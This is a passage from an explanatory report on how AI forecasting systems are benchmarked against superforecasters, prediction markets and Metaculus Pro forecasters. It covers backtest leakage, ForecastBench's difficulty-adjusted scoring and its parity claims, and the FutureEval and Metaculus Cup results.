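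The wording of a question can also reveal its answer, especially when a program writes questions from later news reports. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask that unless it had happened. The dataset containing this question also included altered versions of its questions to produce more "no" answers, but Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.

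### Tuning on the test

A developer who tries 20 versions of a system on the same questions and keeps the best one will usually overestimate how good it is, because some of its lead is luck. Alur and colleagues tested the parts of their system on the same 498 questions they used for their main comparison with superforecasters. Their choices could therefore have looked better than they were through luck, except for the strength of the final correction, which came from earlier theory.

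Luck matters more when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose 100 test questions all depend on who wins the 2024 US presidential election, and the race is a coin toss. A version that gives 50% on each question scores 0.25. A version that forecasts as if one candidate were certain to win scores 0 if that candidate wins and 1 otherwise, which averages 0.5. The second approach is worse on average, but if the developer tries several such versions that favor different candidates, one of them will probably get the best score. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, since a version that does well by luck in one period is unlikely to do so in all of them.

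### Storing the web pages in advance

*Bench to the Future* (2025) addresses the search problem by having the system research each question in a fixed collection of web pages instead of on the live web. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes it as an offline benchmark that pairs resolved questions with pages collected beforehand.

Searching an archive of pages saved before the outcome prevents leaks from later edits, live price boxes and the rankings of today's search engines. It also lets developers repeat a test under the same conditions. The search results can still reflect hindsight if the archive's search tool ranks pages with a recently trained model, so Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older model or simple word matching.

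Freezing the pages doesn't remove what the model learned in training, so a fixed set of questions becomes less useful as new models train on later text. It also doesn't prevent badly chosen questions or tuning on the test. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that the system can find only what the benchmark's creators thought to collect. That makes the benchmark a poor test of a system whose main strength is finding unusual sources.

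Two newer benchmarks are designed to keep their questions recent. *FutureSim* (2026) replays dated news articles and has 330 questions that resolved in the first three months of 2026, after the tested models' cutoffs. FABench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, can generate new questions for any date and currently has 287. On about a quarter of them, agents built on eight leading models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. This is not necessarily a sign of poor forecasting, because even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would do worse than 50% on some questions. If the true probability were always 75%, she would do worse on about a quarter of them.

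### Claims of human-level accuracy

Some researchers were already claiming in 2024 that language models had caught up with people at forecasting. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, by Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, combined forecasts from several language models and concluded that the combination rivalled a human crowd. FutureSearch later criticised the paper's protection against leakage. The paper is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are long out of date.

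The Center for AI Safety made a bolder claim that year for the system behind *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. On 177 past Metaculus questions, it scored 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the human crowd, but only after a statistical correction that the crowd's forecasts didn't receive. Without the correction, it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Halawi tried the system on different questions and could not reproduce the result.

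The AIA Forecaster has a much stronger case. These are its main results, with lower scores better:

| Test | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set | 498 | 0.1076 | Superforecasters, 0.1110 |
| ForecastBench, updated set | 602 | 0.1099 | Superforecasters, 0.1152 |
| Market questions within the original set | 76 | 0.0753 | Superforecasters, 0.0740 |
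| Heavily traded markets | 1,610 | 0.1258 | Market price, 0.1106 |
| Live markets | 64 | 0.1002 | Market price, 0.1111 |

The superforecaster figure is based on the median of about eight people's forecasts on each question. On the original set, the system leads by 0.0034. If the two were equally accurate, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and the gap on the updated set would arise about 9% of the time. The updated set adds less evidence than a separate test would, because it is a later snapshot of the same benchmark and the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. Neither result shows that the system is better or that the two are equally accurate.

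The system's lead also depends on the final correction. Without it, the system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters. To check whether the comparison was fair, Alur and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to the superforecasters' forecasts, at the strength that helped them most, and the system still scored better.

To measure leakage, they had a language model look for signs that the system had seen later information, and then checked 502 cases by hand. The model caught 16 of the 25 real leaks and wrongly flagged 65 clean cases. From this they estimated that about 1.65% of search results contained a leak. In a version of the system without the supervisor or the final correction, removing every flagged response worsened the score by only 0.0002. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags worsened the score by only 0.0007. To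 explain the whole lead, the leaks the model missed would have to have helped the system far more than the ones it caught. However, this method looks for explicit signs of later knowledge, so it can't measure the effect of hindsight in the search rankings.

Metaculus still doesn't accept this as proof that the system matches superforecasters, although it thinks the AIA team did the best job of the groups making such claims. It mainly objects that the comparison with superforecasters relied entirely on backtests, which the team acknowledges had some leakage. The live test rules out leakage, but it had only 64 markets and compared the system with market prices rather than superforecasters. Alur and colleagues say that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

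In May 2026 Metaculus also argued that parity claims contradicted the live leaderboards, including ForecastBench's. That objection is weaker now, because in July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems had likely reached parity on ForecastBench. Bradly Stadie, who worked on the AIA report, defends backtesting in a later paper, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, but that paper isn't a reply to Metaculus and doesn't cover leaks through search.

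The heavily traded markets are a harder test than ForecastBench, and the system was clearly less accurate than the market price on them. The AIA results therefore support the claim that the system roughly matched superforecasters on one set of questions from 2024, but not that it matches the best available forecasts in general.

### The Federal Reserve backtest

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the markets and superforecasters on a narrower subject, the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes the test, which ran from November 2024 and included controls for the model's training cutoff. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

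The AI did about as well as the market. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently done better, and its *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times analysis in which they were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's forecast was in the low 90s and the AI's at one point fell below 90%. If the market's forecast was 92% and the AI's was 88%, their Brier scores after the cut would be about 0.006 and 0.014, compared with zero for the superforecasters.

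Confirming differences this small takes many decisions, and the Fed normally makes only eight a year. It made about 13 from November 2024 to the April 2026 meeting, the latest that Good Judgment discusses. Good Judgment gives no overall scores for the AI, so it's hard to say how far ahead the superforecasters were.

The AI's explanations may be more informative than its ranking. According to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. A system that copies the market will match it, which is why Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers will follow the market when it overreacts to news. That criticism is fair for this system but needn't apply to others. On the AIA team's heavily traded markets, a mix of about two-thirds market price and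 one-third AIA forecast scored 0.106, better than the market's 0.111, so the AIA forecasts contained information that the market price did not.

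## ForecastBench: a live comparison with superforecasters

Since 2024, ForecastBench has ruled out leaked answers by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, runs it and publishes new questions every two weeks. The AIA team used old ForecastBench questions for its backtests, but systems on the leaderboards must submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The institute says ForecastBench is the only AI forecasting benchmark that includes superforecasters, and in July 2026 it reported that several AI systems had likely reached parity with them.

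### Questions from data series and prediction platforms

A program generates half of the questions by filling in templates from data series on armed conflict and protest, economic statistics, share prices, and facts recorded on Wikipedia, such as chess ratings. One question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. Another was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, which in the original design ran from a week to ten years ahead.

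The other half come from four forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. ForecastBench calls these "market questions", although people on some of the platforms submit forecasts rather than trade. Examples include whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether the United States would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. Forecasters give only one probability for each market question.

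The program assembles each question set ten days before the forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people. AI teams get the questions 24 hours before the deadline. Each market question comes with the platform's own probability from the day the program assembled the set (the "shown price"), which the superforecasters also received.

A set now contains 250 questions of each kind. The sets in the 2024 paper had 1,000 questions, half of which combined two events, for example by asking for the chance that both would happen. Models did badly on these combined questions. The best model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130, while the superforecasters scored 0.076 (lower is better). The researchers calculated the superforecasters' answers from their forecasts for the separate events, treating the events as unrelated, instead of asking them about the combinations. People who thought about how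 the events were connected would probably have done better still.

### The 2024 panels

In July 2024, Karger and colleagues gave 200 questions to two groups. They recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and each person spent an hour on 20 questions. They also recruited 39 superforecasters, who had nine days and each began alone with 20 questions. About halfway through, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions, and answer more of them. On average, eight superforecasters answered each question, though some questions had only three. Each group's score was the score of its median forecast.

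The superforecasters scored 0.096 (lower is better), the public 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. The superforecasters' lead over both was far too large to attribute to chance. Claude was shown the market price, and the best model that wasn't shown it scored 0.136.

These figures give market and dataset questions equal weight, although there were 76 scores on market questions and 422 on dataset questions. A plain average of all 498 scores gives the superforecasters 0.111, the figure the AIA team compared its own result with. Some market questions were still open, so the researchers scored them against the platform's latest crowd forecast. This probably favours forecasters who stay close to the crowd.

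### Three leaderboards

The institute began separating models from more elaborate systems in October 2025, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* There are now three boards:

- The baseline board tracks models on their own, with no search, no scaffold and no shown price.
- The tournament board allows any method and gives entrants the shown price. Outside teams can enter, and the July parity claim rests on this board.
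- The preliminary board ranks new entries on dataset questions only, usually about ten days after they submit their forecasts.

An entry joins the tournament leaderboard after 50 days, because rankings based on fewer results are unstable. Rankings still change after that. Dominus, the pseudonymous forum writer who reanalysed ForecastBench in August 2026, cites the institute's finding that only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions at 50 days stay there.

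In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* complained that people were citing the preliminary board as evidence that models had matched superforecasters, even though superforecasters still led the tournament board, by a large margin on market questions.

### Adjusting for difficulty

The superforecasters made forecasts only once, in July 2024, so they have no questions in common with current systems. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty from each Brier score.

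For a market question, this estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the market's squared error is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has a squared error of 0.01, so her adjusted score is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. A negative score means she did better than the market.

By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. The institute then adds back the market's average error over the whole pool of market questions, which was 0.0769. The result, 0.0596, is roughly what the superforecasters would score on questions of average difficulty. The last step converts this to a scale on which higher is better:

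Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √score).

The square root of 0.0596 is 0.244, so the superforecasters' published index was 75.6. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced this scale in March 2026, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, because few people find squared probabilities intuitive. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Someone would score 75.6 by giving 75.6% to every event that happened and 24.4% to every event that didn't. The index is not the percentage of questions the superforecasters got right.

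The article first claimed that the new scale was proper, like the Brier score, but the institute published a correction after readers pointed out that it isn't. On a single question with a true chance of 70%, an honest forecaster expects to score 58 points, but one who claims to be certain expects 70. The problem doesn't affect the rankings, and it nearly disappears with ten independent questions because the institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root.

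Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that jointly estimates how hard each question was and how good each forecaster is. This model can compare forecasters indirectly. Suppose the superforecasters beat an older model by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and a new system beats the same model by 0.04 on questions from 2026. The new system then appears to be 0.01 better than the superforecasters. But the older model's information grows more out of date. If its forecasts had become 0.02 worse by 2026, the new system would be 0.01 worse than the superforecasters. The institute tries to limit this error by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

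The published description of the method matches what Dominus found in the scoring code. Dominus also calculated the pool average both from the institute's daily files and by working backwards from the published index, and the results agreed. According to Dominus, the institute's methodology paper tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill was known. The adjusted ranking correlated 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for Metaculus's Peer score and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. This is good evidence that the adjustment is better than the alternatives, but a simulation can't show how much error remains on real questions.

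The published index also drifts because the pool average changes as questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the pool average rose by 37%. Their forecasts hadn't changed, and their adjusted score was still −0.0173. Index values from different dates therefore can't be compared directly.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

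These are the overall scores that the institute has published, with lower scores better:

| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI entry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi and xAI, tied) | 0.017 |

The first row directly compares forecasts on the same questions, while the later rows depend on the difficulty adjustment. The public fell behind much sooner, with its median forecast dropping from second on the leaderboard in 2024 to 22nd a year later.

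The July 2026 announcement came several months before the dates projected by the institute's trend lines. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, led by three from Torchcast. On the tournament board, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry had also passed them on market questions. Cassi's was the first named system to do so. The institute described entries from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in the overall ranking, which combines both kinds of question.

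The drifting index does not explain the change on market questions, because the institute adds the same pool average to everyone's score. In April the superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment, and in August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6. Without the pool average, the best AI entry went from about 0.002 worse than the market price to 0.022 better, while the superforecasters stayed 0.017 better.

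### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

The institute gives a p-value for each of the leading systems. Cassi's is 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values are 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. By convention, researchers reject equal accuracy only when the p-value is below 0.05, so the institute couldn't reject it for any of these systems.

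But this doesn't show that they are equally accurate. With only ten questions, almost any two forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable, because luck would outweigh the difference in skill. A p-value of 0.14 is actually weak evidence that they differ, since a gap at least that large would arise only about one time in seven if they were equally accurate.

Dominus's figures for market questions leave it uncertain whether Cassi or the superforecasters forecast better. Cassi beat the market price by 0.0220 (95% confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). If these errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.029 in Cassi's favour to about 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. The latter would match the overall gap in October 2025, when the institute said that superforecasters still outperformed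 every model.

The overall comparison also includes dataset questions, for which the superforecasters have 521 results. But the 57 market questions count for half of the score, and they alone leave an uncertainty of about 0.012 in either direction. To demonstrate parity, the institute would have to choose in advance a gap too small to matter, perhaps 0.005, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. That would take far more questions than the superforecasters have answered.

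The leading AI systems look somewhat better than they are because they are the top scorers among many entries. The tournament leaderboard had 273 entries in August, and the top one probably benefited from luck as well as skill. The superforecasters had only one entry, so their score doesn't have this selection bias.

The institute reasonably cautioned that the confidence intervals overlapped a lot, that the results might shift as more questions resolved, and that they fitted parity better than AI superiority. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likewise took "parity" to mean only that AI and superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable. "Likely parity" is a fair summary if it means that the best estimates are now close together, but it doesn't prove that no meaningful gap remains.

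### Human forecasts from 2024

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* about a week after the July announcement. Its first objection is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The institute accepts part of this, and said in July that its statistical link between the two becomes less reliable over time.

If the difficulty adjustment works, a superforecaster score from 2024 is as useful as one from 2026, unless superforecasters have changed. They may have, because they can now use language models in their research. The July result is therefore weak evidence of how AI systems compare with superforecasters who use AI.

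The market price may also not be a constant standard. Its average error rose between April and August, but that alone can't show whether the questions were harder or the prices were less accurate for their difficulty. If prices had become less accurate, beating them would take less skill than it did in 2024, and the adjustment would overstate the newer systems' skill relative to the superforecasters'. If prices had become more accurate, the adjustment would understate it.

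Dominus also checked whether the mix of questions gave some forecasters an advantage, since the market price is easier to match or beat when it is close to 50%. The average forecaster's result relative to the market varied by 0.035 between questions with the most and least certain prices, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the stronger entries it varied by only 0.013. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would improve their score by just 0.0006.

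### Teams and updating

Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. It cites the Good Judgment Project's finding that teams beat individuals.

The complaint about teams is only partly right, because the 2024 panel had a group stage for about half of the nine days. A standing team would still have had much more time together, and some questions had only three forecasters. The institute also scored a simple median, without giving more weight to forecasters with better records or extremizing the result, though extremizing had added little for superforecasters in the past.

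The complaint that superforecasters can't update their forecasts is correct, but AI systems can't either. Both submit one forecast for each question and date. The comparison is fair in this respect, but it leaves out a skill that helped superforecasters in the original tournament. AI systems might be even better at updating, since a program can rerun a forecast every hour, but ForecastBench doesn't test this.

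A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How well can large language models predict the future*, the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post, made the opposite objection. The institute was comparing one model with the median forecast of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. The commenter thought it would be fairer to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters. The objection applies well to GPT-4.5 but is much weaker for Cassi's July result, because Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models.

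### The choice of questions

The institute gave special weight to Cassi's lead on market questions because these often require judgment about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly require looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do well. Good Judgment replies that many market questions are data questions too. It cites two of the institute's own examples, which a forecaster could approach with a table of past results: whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

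This objection limits what the result means, but it doesn't show that the comparison is biased, since the superforecasters' questions came from the same platforms. Good Judgment's clients ask about emerging risks and unprecedented political situations, often with little data, and they usually want a range of outcomes rather than a yes or no. ForecastBench so far has only yes-or-no questions. Half of its market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so their outcomes already seemed nearly certain.

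Good Judgment says language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its client work, but it admits its sample is small, and it has a commercial reason to say that superforecasters are better. It also quoted Metaculus's statement that professional forecasters had led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, but that is out of date. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead over a team of the ten best bots had shrunk to 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to luck.

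### Copying the shown price

The most serious objection is that an AI system could do well on market questions by repeating the price it was given. GPT-4.5 did almost exactly this. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices it was shown. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. Staying so close to the price explains why it was still the best model on market questions in October 2025, after several newer models had been added. On the baseline board, where models don't see the price, scores on market questions were improving more than twice as fast as on the tournament board.

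Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't mention copying. In April it had suggested that other entrants were probably looking up live prices just before submitting. A live price is more useful than the price shown, which is ten days old by the deadline. On 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both, the newer price scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843 (lower is better).

Dominus's analysis, *The Copier Line*, calculates what a forecaster would score by copying. Anyone who submitted the market price from the due date would have an adjusted score of exactly zero, because the institute uses that price to measure difficulty. The other figures follow from the formula above:

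| Forecaster | Adjusted score (lower is better) | With pool average added | Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, May 2026 entry | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the due-date price | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.3 |
| Copy of the shown price | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.9 |

Copying the market price can't alone explain how Cassi passed the superforecasters, because a pure copier would have finished well below them. Cassi uses the price, but the superforecasters used it too. One of them wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". On market questions, both scores therefore measure how much a forecaster can add to a price that everyone has seen.

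Most AI entries don't improve on the market prices they are shown. The institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. Without the price, their median index on market questions was 51.5, little better than answering 50% every time. With it, the median was 68.1, lower than the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating the price.

Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, and reports that 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None did significantly better after a correction for the lucky results expected from so many tests.

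Some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price they were shown. Dominus describes the test as a comparison with that price, but the adjusted scores used in it measure performance against the due-date price, which is more accurate. In a simpler count on the published leaderboard, with no significance test, 204 of 273 entries were at or below the score for copying the shown price, and 69 were above it. The due-date price is still a fair standard for a system with web search, which could have looked it up.

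Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market. Considered alone, their p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that they need no correction because others had singled them out before the analysis. This argument works for the superforecasters, who have been the human standard since 2024, but it is less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi in July because it topped the market ranking, and the August test presumably used many of the same forecasts. Results on questions that opened after July would be a cleaner test.

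Some of the other leading entries may be copying market prices. In one anonymous entry in the top 30, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. This doesn't prove copying, because many prices are close to 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters will often agree with the market anyway.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a similar conclusion by estimating how much information a forecast adds to the market price. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading models added close to none, and larger models did no better. The superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though they took part in only one round. The preprint covers frontier models, so its result may not apply to a specialised system like Cassi's. The AIA Forecaster, for example,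 did add information to market prices in its backtest.

### The next human round

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions and a new format that asks for quantiles, such as the value that a share price has a 95% chance of staying below. No results seem to have appeared by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published on November 19, still relied on the July announcement, although Alexander had talked to people at the institute. He cited ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, but the ForecastBench results alone don't support a claim that strong.

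A new round would let people and current systems answer the same questions at the same time, so the comparison would no longer depend on a chain of older models. Its first results will probably come from dataset questions, which can resolve within weeks, while many market questions stay open for months. To tell a gap of 0.01 from luck, the institute would also need many more resolved market questions than the 57 it has from 2024.

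Good Judgment expects little from repeating the old format. It has proposed a contest in which people and AI systems would continuously update their forecasts on questions nominated by government and business decision-makers, and all the forecasts would be public.

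## Tournaments and prediction markets

Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, so its comparisons don't depend on human forecasts from 2024. It now calls its bot tournaments FutureEval. In most seasons, a team of ten Pro forecasters has also answered some of the questions. The best bots were far behind the Pros until mid-2025, but in 2026 the two teams were nearly level.

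### How FutureEval works

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament that ran from January to April 2026. It had 173 bots, and Metaculus ran more than 60 of them. A new question opened every two hours, and the bots had 90 minutes to answer it. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15.

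Metaculus picked about a third of the questions at random for the Pros, and 99 of these counted. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days. They couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, but they could look for a prediction market on the same event.

With so many bots, a few would beat the Pros by luck, so Metaculus compares the Pros with a single team of bots. The team is the ten bots that score best on questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot can't get onto it through lucky answers to the Pros' questions. But both sets of questions cover the same months, so a bot that guessed right about one major event may have scored better on both.

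On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is then

100 × ln(*b* / *p*),

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what happened and *p* is the probability that the Pros gave to it. A positive score means the bots did better. Suppose the Pros say 80% and the bots say 75%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.75 / 0.80), or −6.5. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.25 / 0.20), or +22.3. A team that is more confident and usually right will therefore win most questions by a little and lose the others by a lot. In spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average was close to zero.

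A single question can have a large effect on the average score. Metaculus gives the example of a question about how well bots would do in one of its quarterly contests. The Pros gave a probability of 0.7%, relying too much on the bots' poor early rankings of 277th and 299th. The bots, which had failed to find those rankings, gave 81%, and the event happened. A forecast of 81% against 0.7% scores about 475 points. Averaged over 99 questions, that is nearly 5 points, more than the gap between the teams in spring 2026.

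### Results since 2024

These are the bot team's average scores against the Pros:

| Season | Head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

On a yes-or-no question where the Pros gave the actual outcome 60%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it about 59%.

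The summer interval is an estimate based on the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring result, but its interval is wider. The change between the two seasons could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). Pooling them gives a score of about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to 2. The Pros may still be slightly better, but they no longer have the large lead they had in 2025.

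The bots seemed to get worse in early 2025, but this may be partly because the questions changed. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus notes that the Pros' lead tends to be larger on the numeric and multiple-choice questions added later. The change in questions can't explain the improvement in 2026, because the bots improved on every type. Between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, their score rose from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple-choice questions, and from −23.2 to +3.5 on numeric ones. The spring multiple-choice score comes from only 9 questions and the numeric score from fewer than 30, so both are very uncertain.

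Bots can also gain points on some numeric questions without forecasting better. If a question about aircraft deliveries accepts decimals, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers, which is hard for a person to do by clicking on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of these questions when it notices the problem.

Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans* reports that in the first season the bot team was worse than the Pros at both calibration and discrimination. It was also less consistent. On sets of questions where two probabilities should have added up to a third, the bot team's sum was 24% too high on average, while the Pros' was 2% too high. By the next season the top bot was well calibrated, and Metaculus attributed the Pros' remaining lead to better discrimination.

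The series has no result for fall 2025, so it's unclear how quickly the bots caught up. The intervals for the first four seasons are also wide enough that the bots' true score could have been about −15 in all of them.

Only a team of the best specialised bots has matched the Pros, and an ordinary language model with a simple prompt is still well behind. In May 2026, Metaculus's synthesis *AI Forecasting in 2026* put the best simple bot about 16 Peer points behind the Pros. This gap is why Metaculus (2026) projected in February that models would not pass the Pros until mid-2027, although the bot team nearly matched them that spring. The Pros use language models too, so FutureEval compares bots with people who have some help from AI.

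### Individual bots and large teams

The Pros did much better in the individual rankings. In spring 2026 they took nine of the top ten places, and only two bots finished above any of them. In summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten. Metaculus considers these rankings less reliable than the team comparison, because comparing more individuals makes it more likely that luck puts one of them in the wrong place.

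Nearly every Pro beat every bot in spring, yet the team contest was close. One likely reason is that combining forecasts helped the bots more than the Pros. The Pros could discuss each question, so each Pro's forecast probably already reflected much of what the others knew, whereas the bots worked separately. The best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

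The other reason is that Metaculus ranks individuals by their total score, so missing questions lowers their rank. Preseen-Chestnut, one of Preseen's bots, averaged 23.2 points on the questions it answered, better than six of the ten Pros. It finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average is less certain than the Pros', and might have been lower on the full set.

As in spring, very large teams did worse. In summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Someone who wants a good combined forecast therefore needs to know which bots have done well before.

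### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. In summer 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot alone, and told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

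This is consistent with the summer FutureEval result, where four Pros finished ahead of every bot, because the human competitors were different. Metaculus chooses its Pros for their past accuracy and for explaining their forecasts clearly, while anyone can enter the Cup. The Hindustan Times notes that the Cup's human participants, who shared a $5,000 prize, are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, so beating them doesn't show that a bot would beat the Pros.

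The Cup also has only about fifty questions, so luck could easily change the order at the top. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the best bot's average score against the Pros and other bots had a margin of error of about 6 points over 94 questions. On fifty similar questions, the margin would be over 8 points, but less than 5 points separated first place from tenth.

The Cup rankings change a lot. People took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup, with Preseen third. Partway through the summer Cup, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten had returned to the top ten, and Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th. On August 20, about two weeks before the end, de Neufville recorded bots in first, fourth and fifth place. He calls recent tournament results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", even though he works with Preseen and has an interest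 in making them sound impressive.

FutureEval also scores one forecast at a fixed time, whereas Cup entrants can update their forecasts and earn more points the longer they stay close to the right answer. This gives bots an advantage because they can keep checking the news. For recent Cup questions, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Such checking is valuable, but it may put a bot ahead of people who reason just as well and have less time.

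Entrants can also learn from other forecasters. The main Metaculus site eventually shows participants the community prediction, which combines everyone's forecasts and gives more weight to recent ones. This prediction would have ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. People and bots can start from it, so a high place in the Cup doesn't show how well an entrant would forecast without seeing the community prediction.

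Finally, answering more questions improves an entrant's rank. In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple Metaculus bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. But *AI Forecasting in 2026* found that only 54 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those, in the lower half. Similarly, when Metaculus' o1 bot came 25th out of 617 in 2025, Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the bot was better than 95% of participants.

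Answering every question isn't enough to win, though, since dozens of people also answer most of them. The Cup is good evidence that a cheap bot can compete with the most active people on an open platform. FutureEval is a better test of whether bots match the best forecasters, because it uses selected professionals, hides their forecasts and has about twice as many questions.

### FutureX and Prophet Arena

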